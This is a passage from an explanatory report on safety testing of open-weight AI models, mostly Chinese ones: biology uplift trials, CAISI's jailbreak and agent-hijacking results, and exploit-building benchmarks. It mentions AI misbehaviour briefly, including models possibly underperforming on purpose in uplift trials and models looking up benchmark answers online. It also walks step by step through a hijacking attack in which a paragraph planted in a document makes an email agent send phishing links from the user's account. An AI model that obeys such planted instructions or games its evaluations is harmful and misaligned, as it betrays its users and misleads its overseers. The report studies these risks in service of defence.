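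The accuracy of R1's answers was the weakest part of the case against it. R1 scored about 17 out of 100 on Anthropic's pathogen tasks, and its updated version scored about 22. Ho and Berg explain that low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that cannot answer test questions is unlikely to be much help with the real work, which is harder, but even a model that does well may fail in practice because tests leave out so much of a real project. R1's low scores are therefore fairly strong evidence that it added little, although its success on the hardest weaponization questions is a reason for some caution.

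That reassurance does not apply to newer open models. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI published tests of Beam, its first open-weight model, and 12 other open models, many of them Chinese. One test had 100 practical questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Each question listed several statements, and a model got credit only if it picked every correct one and no others. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert on questions in their own field.

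SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in virology. On the questions that Reflection AI used, experts scored 21.1%, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52%, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, scored highest at 56.4%. According to Ho and Berg, SecureBio intended the questions to have answers that people could not find on the internet. Models that anyone can download can now plausibly give accurate answers that are hard to find elsewhere, at least in tests.

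### Is missing knowledge what stops attackers?

Sceptics say an attacker needs much more than information. Ho and Berg discuss two obstacles that written tests largely miss. One is the need for tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing the work and find hard to put into words. The other is the need for a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed.

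Models clearly do help with work on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outperformed experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The study was fairly small, with ten people from non-scientific backgrounds on the written tasks and 47 with scientific training on the coding tasks.

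By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But nobody knew whether that ability would help a beginner succeed at laboratory work. To find out, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 of them were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

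Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. There were too few successes to tell whether the models helped or hindered. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

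There were some signs that the models helped. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

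Participants in the trial used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the weak results. The trial did not include DeepSeek's models, but R1 did much worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's pathogen tasks, so it would probably have helped novices even less.

A reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND casts doubt on whether the trial proved that hands-on skill is the real barrier, as many people believed. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and then join them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who had requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly, yet only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work.

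*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. Only the other 29 had a chance of success, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models often gave bad advice, and the paper found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, repeating the trial with current models might well show more uplift.

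Some biosecurity researchers doubt that lack of laboratory skill offers much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate basic techniques, which they say a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, which can take years. In their view, the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic techniques. They point to the 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

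Active Site's trial suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least for people working alone. Participants had eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and a harmless virus, yet 144 of the 153 did not complete the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to find the equipment and materials, but might be more determined and could take longer than eight weeks.

Only one of these trials included a Chinese model, and it tested planning rather than laboratory work. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. An expert scored each plan against 14 criteria. The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but the median was zero in both groups, so a few people must account for nearly all the difference. Reflection AI concluded that Beam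 gave novices no material uplift.

The trial is weak evidence for that conclusion. It was very small, and it had no internet-only group, so it could compare the two models but not measure what either added to a search engine. Reflection AI also had an interest in a result that would support Beam's release. Still, at least half of the people with Kimi K3 wrote plans that earned no points, which makes it hard to believe that a strong open model can turn any novice into a competent planner.

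*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar gap across the evidence as a whole, with large uplift in information but low and uncertain uplift in carrying out a project from start to finish. It also raises the possibility that a model could recognise an uplift trial and underperform, which would make the results look too reassuring. No settled method for running such trials exists yet. NIST is taking comments on a draft guide to evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027.

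### Does releasing the model raise the risk?

A knowledgeable model adds to the risk only if it gives attackers something they could not already get. Anthropic itself concluded that R1 did not. Its tests support that conclusion, as does the laboratory trial, in which models stronger than R1 helped novices modestly at most.

Reflection AI judged Beam by whether it would add to the risk that existing open models already posed, so it used Kimi K3 as the benchmark. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of one release. But if every developer does this, the total risk can keep growing even if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

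In May 2025, Steven Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, wrote about his concern over this kind of growth. A week earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological weapons. Ho and Berg thought this precaution was largely justified, even though they did not find strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build such weapons.

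*Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (Adler, 2025) asked what would happen if DeepSeek matched Claude Opus 4 and released the model without guardrails. Anyone could download it, nobody could enforce protections on the copies, and American law would not apply to the developer. Adler's warning was about a later model than R1, which he described as "not yet highly capable in this domain", so R1's weakness in biology does not refute it. He acknowledged that Anthropic had an incentive to criticise R1, that few people want to carry out a biological attack, and that laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than know-how.

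Amodei cared less about whether a model was open. He told ChinaTalk that the most important thing was how powerful it was. He did not want China to get a very powerful model, by theft or by public release, and if a model was not very powerful, he saw no cause for concern "either way". This is compatible with Adler's view. Publishing the weights of a weak model does little harm, whatever questions it answers, but publishing them matters a great deal once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, because nobody can recall the copies. By this reasoning, R1's failure to refuse was mainly a bad sign about how DeepSeek might release a stronger model.

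Amodei's forecast that models might become dangerous in 2025 or 2026 has held up better than the headlines about R1. Within four months, his company could no longer rule out the danger in Claude Opus 4, and by late 2026 several open models were outscoring experts on questions about dangerous pathogens. But none of these trials has shown that a model enables novices to make a biological weapon. The only large laboratory trial among them used models that are now more than a year old, and it did not test people with laboratory experience, who may benefit more from a model's help.

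## The US government evaluation of September 2025

Much of the early evidence against R1 came from companies with a commercial interest. On 30 September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre at NIST, published its own evaluation. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes it as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models. CAISI's jailbreak tests gave much the same result as earlier ones. Its newer and more striking finding was that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far more likely than those built on American models to follow instructions planted by an outsider.

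### What CAISI compared

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre must also look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. The announcement mentions no similar search of American systems. By late 2026 NIST was calling the centre by a new name, CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

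CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models were the original R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1, released in August 2025. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and the open-weight gpt-oss, along with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The comparison covered 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with academic institutions and federal agencies.

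Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran all the models from local copies of their weights. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the weights of the other three. CAISI therefore tested DeepSeek's models without the filter DeepSeek uses on its own service, while developers' filters may have protected GPT-5 and Opus 4.

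The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking. On Cybench, a hacking test, GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 scored 40%. GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. In 2026, however, NIST found that the newer DeepSeek V4 cost less than other models of similar capability.

### How agent hijacking works

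One of CAISI's planted instructions shows how agent hijacking works. According to NIST, CAISI wrote the attack for AgentDojo, a public framework for testing agents. The user's request below is an invented example.

1. A user gives an agent access to email, calendar and files, and asks it to summarise the documents for tomorrow's meetings.
2. An attacker has already slipped a paragraph into one of those documents. It tells the agent to write to everyone the user is due to meet and include a link to some "meeting notes".
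3. The agent opens the document because the task requires it. The model receives the attacker's paragraph in the same stream of text as the user's request, and nothing but its training helps it tell which of the two to obey.
4. If it obeys the paragraph, it looks up the calendar, composes a personal message to each contact and sends them all from the user's account. The link leads to a page that the attacker controls.

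This is phishing, a message that poses as something trustworthy to trick the person who opens it. It is unusually convincing here because it comes from a colleague's actual account and mentions a real meeting. The user may not notice anything, since the agent can still deliver the summary.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests may do little against hijacking, because a hijacker's request can be an ordinary one, such as emailing notes to colleagues. To resist, the model has to detect that the request came from the wrong person.

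CAISI's other additions to AgentDojo included an instruction to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. Before evaluating DeepSeek, CAISI had often made the agent comply with the new attacks.

### What the tests found

Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on two leading American models, GPT-5 and Opus 4. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials.

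NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the other two presumably did worse overall. One of them, V3.1, was newer and more capable, so greater capability evidently hadn't made DeepSeek's models harder to hijack.

The ratio of 12 does not show how often the attacks worked, because success rates of 12% and 1% would produce it, as would 60% and 5%. Among press accounts of the full report, Ticong gives the success rates for stealing two-factor codes (the one-time codes that confirm a login), and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives those for phishing. The jailbreak figures come from NIST's announcement.

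| Test | DeepSeek model | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent sends phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (the leading model) |
| Hijacked agent tries to steal two-factor codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Model answers malicious requests under a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |

Ticong mentions a gap of comparable size for malware, but neither Ticong nor NIST's announcement gives a rate. The table's figures come from three different DeepSeek models, so they cannot show which kind of attack works best.

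A rate of 4% is still not safe for an agent that reads email all day. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 37% success rate needs two attempts for a better than even chance of at least one success, and an attacker with a 4% rate needs 17. A persistent attacker would therefore need longer to succeed against the American models, but a company could not safely give either kind of agent unsupervised access to its passwords.

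For the jailbreak test, NIST used what it calls a common technique on "overtly malicious requests". Its announcement does not give the number of requests, but even with only 50, rates of 94% and 8% would mean 47 answers against four, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. The first range excludes NIST's 94%, so it must come from a different breakdown of the results, perhaps by model or type of request.

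A bigger gap is that the announcement gives no rate for the same requests without the jailbreak, so it does not show how much the jailbreak contributed to the 94%. In earlier tests by Marjanović and colleagues and by DeepSeek, the original R1 gave harmful answers to between 25% and 30% of direct requests. If R1-0528 behaved similarly, the jailbreak accounted for most of CAISI's result.

### Politics and the numbers

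Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, presented the report as a national victory. "American AI dominates," he said in the announcement, adding that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI tested the models of only one Chinese company, so its results cannot show that foreign AI in general is dangerous.

CAISI was also more modest than the Secretary. The trade news site MeriTalk quotes it as saying that including models in the report does not "assert their superiority over any other model", and that its measurements have known "methodological limitations".

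Some people who share Lutnick's distrust of China were less triumphant. In *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, Jack Burnham accepted the security findings but pointed out that DeepSeek had nearly caught up in science and mathematics, and that its newer models were far better than its older ones. He read the report as a warning that American controls on chip exports were too weak. Lutnick's description of DeepSeek as "trailing far behind" fits the hacking scores much better than the mathematics scores.

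Others defended the report more firmly. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that it confirmed old warnings about Chinese models, and compared the problem to "Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecoms company that the US has restricted on security grounds. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

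Eric Hartford made the fullest attack on the report in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (October 2025). He called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and argued that its purpose was to protect American companies from a free competitor. Hartford discloses that he has a stake too. He makes Dolphin, a family of models he describes as uncensored, and believes users should decide what their models do.

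Hartford is right that the Action Plan and Lutnick's remarks make this look like industrial policy, which is a good reason to check CAISI's numbers against other people's. DeepSeek's own tests support the jailbreak result. The company also found the unfiltered R1 easy to jailbreak, and it had no wish to help the Commerce Department. Hartford does not dispute the finding, and plausibly attributes it to DeepSeek spending less on safety training.

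The hijacking result depends more on CAISI, because DeepSeek's published safety tests covered harmful questions and jailbreaks but not planted instructions. Hartford objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else can reproduce. His objection is fair for those benchmarks, although publishing test questions lets developers train on them. But CAISI had already released its additions to AgentDojo, so outsiders can run similar hijacking tests on DeepSeek's weights.

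An evaluator could also tilt a comparison by choosing benchmarks after seeing the results. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 in 2026, NIST stated that it had committed to the benchmarks in advance. The 2025 announcement contains no such statement. The omission matters most for the claim that American models led on "almost every benchmark", and much less for a gap as wide as the one between 94% and 8%.

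### Is the gap between open and closed models?

Hartford's best objection is that CAISI did not test Llama, Mistral or Falcon, which are also open-weight. He suspects that they would have done badly too. If he is right, the report blamed China for a weakness of open models in general.

CAISI did compare DeepSeek with another open model, gpt-oss, although he writes that it did not. The gpt-oss results are the most useful in the report for settling this question, and they differ between the two kinds of attack.

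Under the jailbreak, DeepSeek's models helped with a majority of the malicious requests, including some about harmful biology and hacking, and CAISI reported that gpt-oss did not. If Ticong's range of 5 to 12% for American models includes gpt-oss, it helped with very few. A developer can therefore publish a model's weights and still train it to resist a well-known jailbreak, but DeepSeek had not trained its models to resist this one.

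Hartford calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". He gives no test results, but he and CAISI could both be right, because CAISI's figure is for one common jailbreaking technique. Someone with the weights can try as many techniques as they like, or retrain the model until it stops refusing.

The evidence against DeepSeek in particular is weaker for hijacking. CAISI found only that gpt-oss was at least as robust as every DeepSeek model, which is consistent with either a large lead or a tie with R1-0528. The factor of 12 compares R1-0528 with GPT-5 and Opus 4, which are closed models, rather than with an American open-weight model. Some of that gap, possibly much of it, may reflect a difference between the best closed models and open models from any country.

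The evaluation also included only one open American model, which is too small a sample. Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, and if CAISI had included it, DeepSeek's jailbreak result would probably have looked much less exceptional. All the American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so "US models" is too broad a name for them. MeriTalk points out that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was missing even though it had produced misinformation and hateful language.

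Hartford also wanted a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3, from 2020. That might have shown that American companies once had the same problem, but it would not have helped anyone choosing a model in September 2025, when GPT-3 was long out of date. Age does not explain DeepSeek's results either, because V3.1 came out in the same month as GPT-5 and gpt-oss.

His complaint about cost is mistaken. He writes that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token" and that CAISI gave no method. CAISI compared the cost of completing whole tasks, and a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses more of them or has to try again. According to Daily Security Review, the report explains why it paired V3.1 with GPT-5-mini and acknowledges the limits of that choice. MeriTalk wrongly reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more. If GPT-5-mini costs 35% less, V3.1 costs about 54% more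 (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54).

### Testing weights without the service

CAISI tested bare weights, which put DeepSeek at a disadvantage in the jailbreak test. DeepSeek's filter had stopped most of R1's unsafe answers in the company's own experiment, so a test of the hosted service would very likely have produced a figure well below 94%. Comparing that figure with those for GPT-5 and Opus 4 would have been fairer.

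The objection does not explain away the weakness of DeepSeek's weights, though. If CAISI ran gpt-oss from local weights, as Ticong reports, that model had no hosted filter either, and it still resisted the jailbreak. A company that downloads R1 also gets the model CAISI tested, without DeepSeek's filter. The 94% is a fair measure of the risk to that company, though not to someone using DeepSeek's app.

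A filter like DeepSeek's would probably do less against hijacking. It first checks the user's message for sensitive keywords, but a planted instruction arrives in a document and may contain nothing more suspicious than a request to send an email. CAISI's hijacking result may therefore also apply to agents on DeepSeek's hosted service, but a test of the weights cannot confirm that.

Hartford also accuses NIST of conflating DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with a local copy of the model. He invites readers to run the weights on their own machines and check the network traffic. He is right that a local copy sends no data out, and that CAISI produced no evidence of spyware or backdoors in the weights, though NIST's announcement does not claim that there are any.

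But his experiment would miss agent hijacking. A model that only answers questions on a laptop cannot send data to anyone, but once its owner connects it to an email account, a planted instruction can make it forward the owner's passwords. The passwords go to whoever planted the instruction, who may have no connection to China or DeepSeek. Running the model locally protects against DeepSeek's data collection but not against hijacking.

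Even a fair comparison of models would leave out much of what determines whether an agent is safe. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), which tested a framework for running agents, recommends examining the whole system a company uses, including its tools, file readers and permissions. The tests revealed three kinds of failure. Malicious text that resembled a normal workflow step could change how the agent interpreted its task. The way a file was represented could change what the model read. Instructions hidden in reusable components could carry over from one job to another. A test of the model alone could easily miss the last two.

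The critics and CAISI give fairly similar advice. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI urged companies to choose models that resist manipulation and to put safeguards around them. Hartford tells developers to test any model they use and to add a second model that screens its inputs and outputs. Such a screen may well miss a politely worded request to email some notes, so it also makes sense to limit what an agent can do without asking. An agent that needs its user's approval before emailing a whole address book cannot carry out the phishing attack alone, whichever model it runs on.

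### How far the results extend

All the hijackings took place in simulations. The simulations show how a model responds once it reads planted instructions, but the risk to a real user also depends on how often attackers plant such instructions and what the agent can access. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI's researchers called their findings preliminary and wanted later work to cover more settings.

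NIST later reviewed transcripts from its capability tests and found that models had sometimes looked up the answers to Cybench's hacking problems online. GPT-5 did so three times, and R1 and R1-0528 never did. Cybench has 40 tasks, so three wrongly credited solutions could account for at most 7.5 percentage points of GPT-5's 34-point lead over V3.1.

The hijacking figures are also specific to the attacks CAISI used. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) reports tests of "resource hijacking", a different attack that exploits the way agents use resources, on newer models running in the same agent software. The attack succeeded 89.6% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 84.1% against DeepSeek V4 Pro and 82.8% against Qwen3.8-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both the models and the attack differed from CAISI's, so these results do not contradict its findings, but they make it unsafe to assume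 that an agent built on an American model will resist an attack its developer has not prepared for.

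## How well later Chinese models were guarded

CAISI's report of September 2025 left open whether weak safeguards were a failing of DeepSeek or of Chinese open models in general. By June 2026 at least seven Chinese developers were producing capable open-weight models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on China's AI and American security. That year, government institutes in the US, Britain and Japan tested models from three of these developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Several of the tests mainly measured what a model could do, with little or no testing of what it would refuse.

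### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private, and V4 Pro did worse on several of these.

To combine many tests into one number, CAISI used item response theory, a method that education researchers developed for comparing students who sit exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

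*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and put the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

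The evaluation covered hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI published no results on refusals, jailbreaks or hijacking, although it had tested DeepSeek's earlier models on all three. Readers therefore cannot tell from its page whether DeepSeek had improved its safeguards.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request on DeepSeek's own service, but that attackers could overcome its refusals 98 to 100% of the time. In earlier tests, R1 had given harmful answers to a quarter or more of direct requests, so DeepSeek had probably improved how its models handled them, though the filter on its hosted service may explain some of the difference.

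Britain's AI Security Institute also found, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, that its hacking tests of recent open models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards", though DeepSeek's V4 Pro occasionally refused a task. The institute put the hacking ability of V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind that of the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open models it had tested through most of 2025. One long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro at DeepSeek's prices, against about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

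### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found mixed results, is the year's most useful official test of safeguards because it covers malicious requests, jailbreaks, biology and hijacking in one model.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks, and even with the most effective one, GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. That jailbreak also tended to make the model's answers less detailed, and so often less useful to an attacker. A year earlier, R1-0528 had answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, though the two tests used different requests, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

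GLM-5.2 behaved quite differently when CAISI gave it hacking work without a stated motive. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. In each task, an agent receives a flawed version of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) it can. CAISI ran ten of these tasks, with up to 300 turns in each, to see when a model would begin to refuse, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

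Security staff also build exploits, often to find out how serious a flaw is, and nothing in an ExploitBench task marks the user as a criminal. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". That is a serious limit, since a competent attacker has little reason to reveal a malicious motive.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The main reassurance about R1 had been its poor knowledge of biology. There is much less reassurance with GLM-5.2, which scored more than twice as high as experts on the virology questions that Reflection AI used.

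The best result was GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, an area where DeepSeek had done very badly in 2025. CAISI hid instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, with four goals for the attacker. For each combination of goal and hiding place, it tried 31 public attacks and used the most effective one in the real test. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used software that keeps writing new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of these than other open models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one goal and one hiding place, so CAISI called the model "potentially more robust" than other Chinese open models.

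CAISI names only Z.ai and DeepSeek as Chinese developers in describing its set-up, so the weaker Chinese models were presumably DeepSeek's. If so, poor resistance to hijacking was not common to all Chinese open models by mid-2026. Their readiness to answer biology questions looks more widespread, although CAISI again tested the Chinese models without outside filters and the closed American models with them, which may explain some of the gap.

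### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of the model's hacking ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks.

The hardest and most serious outcome to achieve in ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

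The institutes also gave the model access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and told it to attack. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven of ten. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for Kimi K3's success rate is wide, from 0.3% to 44.5%.

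The network was easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone had given it a way in.

The institutes had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure the most each model could do. An ordinary customer of those models would meet filters that block some of this work. Kimi K3 scored lower, but its safeguards did not interfere with the tests. The difference in scores therefore overstates the advantage a criminal would gain by choosing an American model.

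The joint test was preliminary and covered only hacking. It had no results for biology, hijacking or openly malicious questions like those GLM-5.2 had refused, so Kimi K3 may have had some of the same protections.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security checks and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners would get access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He took it as a sign that the management of open-weight risks in China was "becoming more sophisticated".

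Z.ai had reason to be careful with GLM-5.3. By the company's own figures, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, although the two share the same base and differ only in later training. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the company had not intended such a large improvement in exploiting them.

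Baptista and Chen list three protections that Z.ai said it had added: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the model and would remain in a downloaded copy. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, which is hard to reconcile with giving everyone the weights. Axios reports that the company admitted it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

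The delay also covered only part of the GLM-5.3 family. The Batch reports that Z.ai had already published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, in the month of the announcement.

Z.ai kept roughly to its timetable and published the weights of its flagship, GLM-5.3, around the end of August. They had been public for more than a month by 6 October, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). The model card gives hacking scores and instructions for running the model locally, but describes no safeguards. In early September, the card showed about 410,000 downloads in the preceding month.

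At the end of September Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time, and concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its choice to compare GLM-5.3 with fully protected Claude models favoured its own products. Still, a bypass rate of at least 64% suggests that whatever Z.ai added during the two weeks did not make the model hard to misuse.

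### What GLM-5.3 could do

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues quote it as calling the model "the most cyber-capable" with open weights.

Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October with a test of the model on all 41 ExploitBench tasks. It had reported only four weeks earlier that the ability to write advanced exploits had not spread far among open models, and it wanted to know whether GLM-5.3 changed that. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives the results:

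| Model | Average score, out of 16 | Tasks in the top stage | Tasks in the top three of five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

At the top stage, an exploit takes control of what the program does next. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of its eight tasks at that stage. The institute ran each exploit to confirm that it worked. The 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 in total.

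The institute nearly missed this because, in its first run, GLM-5.3 submitted no code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks and scored 0.61, below its predecessor. The institute then changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. Other testers' figures suggest the second result is right. Z.ai's own score works out at about 8.7 out of 16, and CAISI got about 9.8 by taking the best of three attempts at each task. A low score from a single set-up is therefore poor evidence that an open model is harmless, especially since attackers can change the settings.

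The Japanese test may also overstate how much damage GLM-5.3 could do in a real attack. It ran V8 without the protections that surround it in a real browser, where taking control of V8 would not be enough to take over someone's computer. All the flaws were already known, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included published accounts of them. The test did not measure refusals.

In separate simulations by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in other tests. Ignoring instructions is a different weakness from being willing to help criminals, and it could cause trouble for honest users as well.

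These results weakened the suggestion in The Batch's August article that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. The article's reason was that Kimi K3 had achieved code execution on none of the ExploitBench tasks, but security partners already had a model that could do it on several. Blanco also reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April because of its hacking ability. The difference is well within chance.

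Three developers had now released models that helped with offensive hacking tasks, which makes it hard to blame DeepSeek alone for the missing safeguards. But some developers were more careful than others. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted known jailbreaks and hijacking attacks, and the company paused before publishing the weights of that model's successor. The successor was still easy to misuse, so a developer's safeguards do not necessarily improve along with its models.

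### Are refusals in an open-weight model pointless?

There is a case for thinking that none of these refusal scores matter much:

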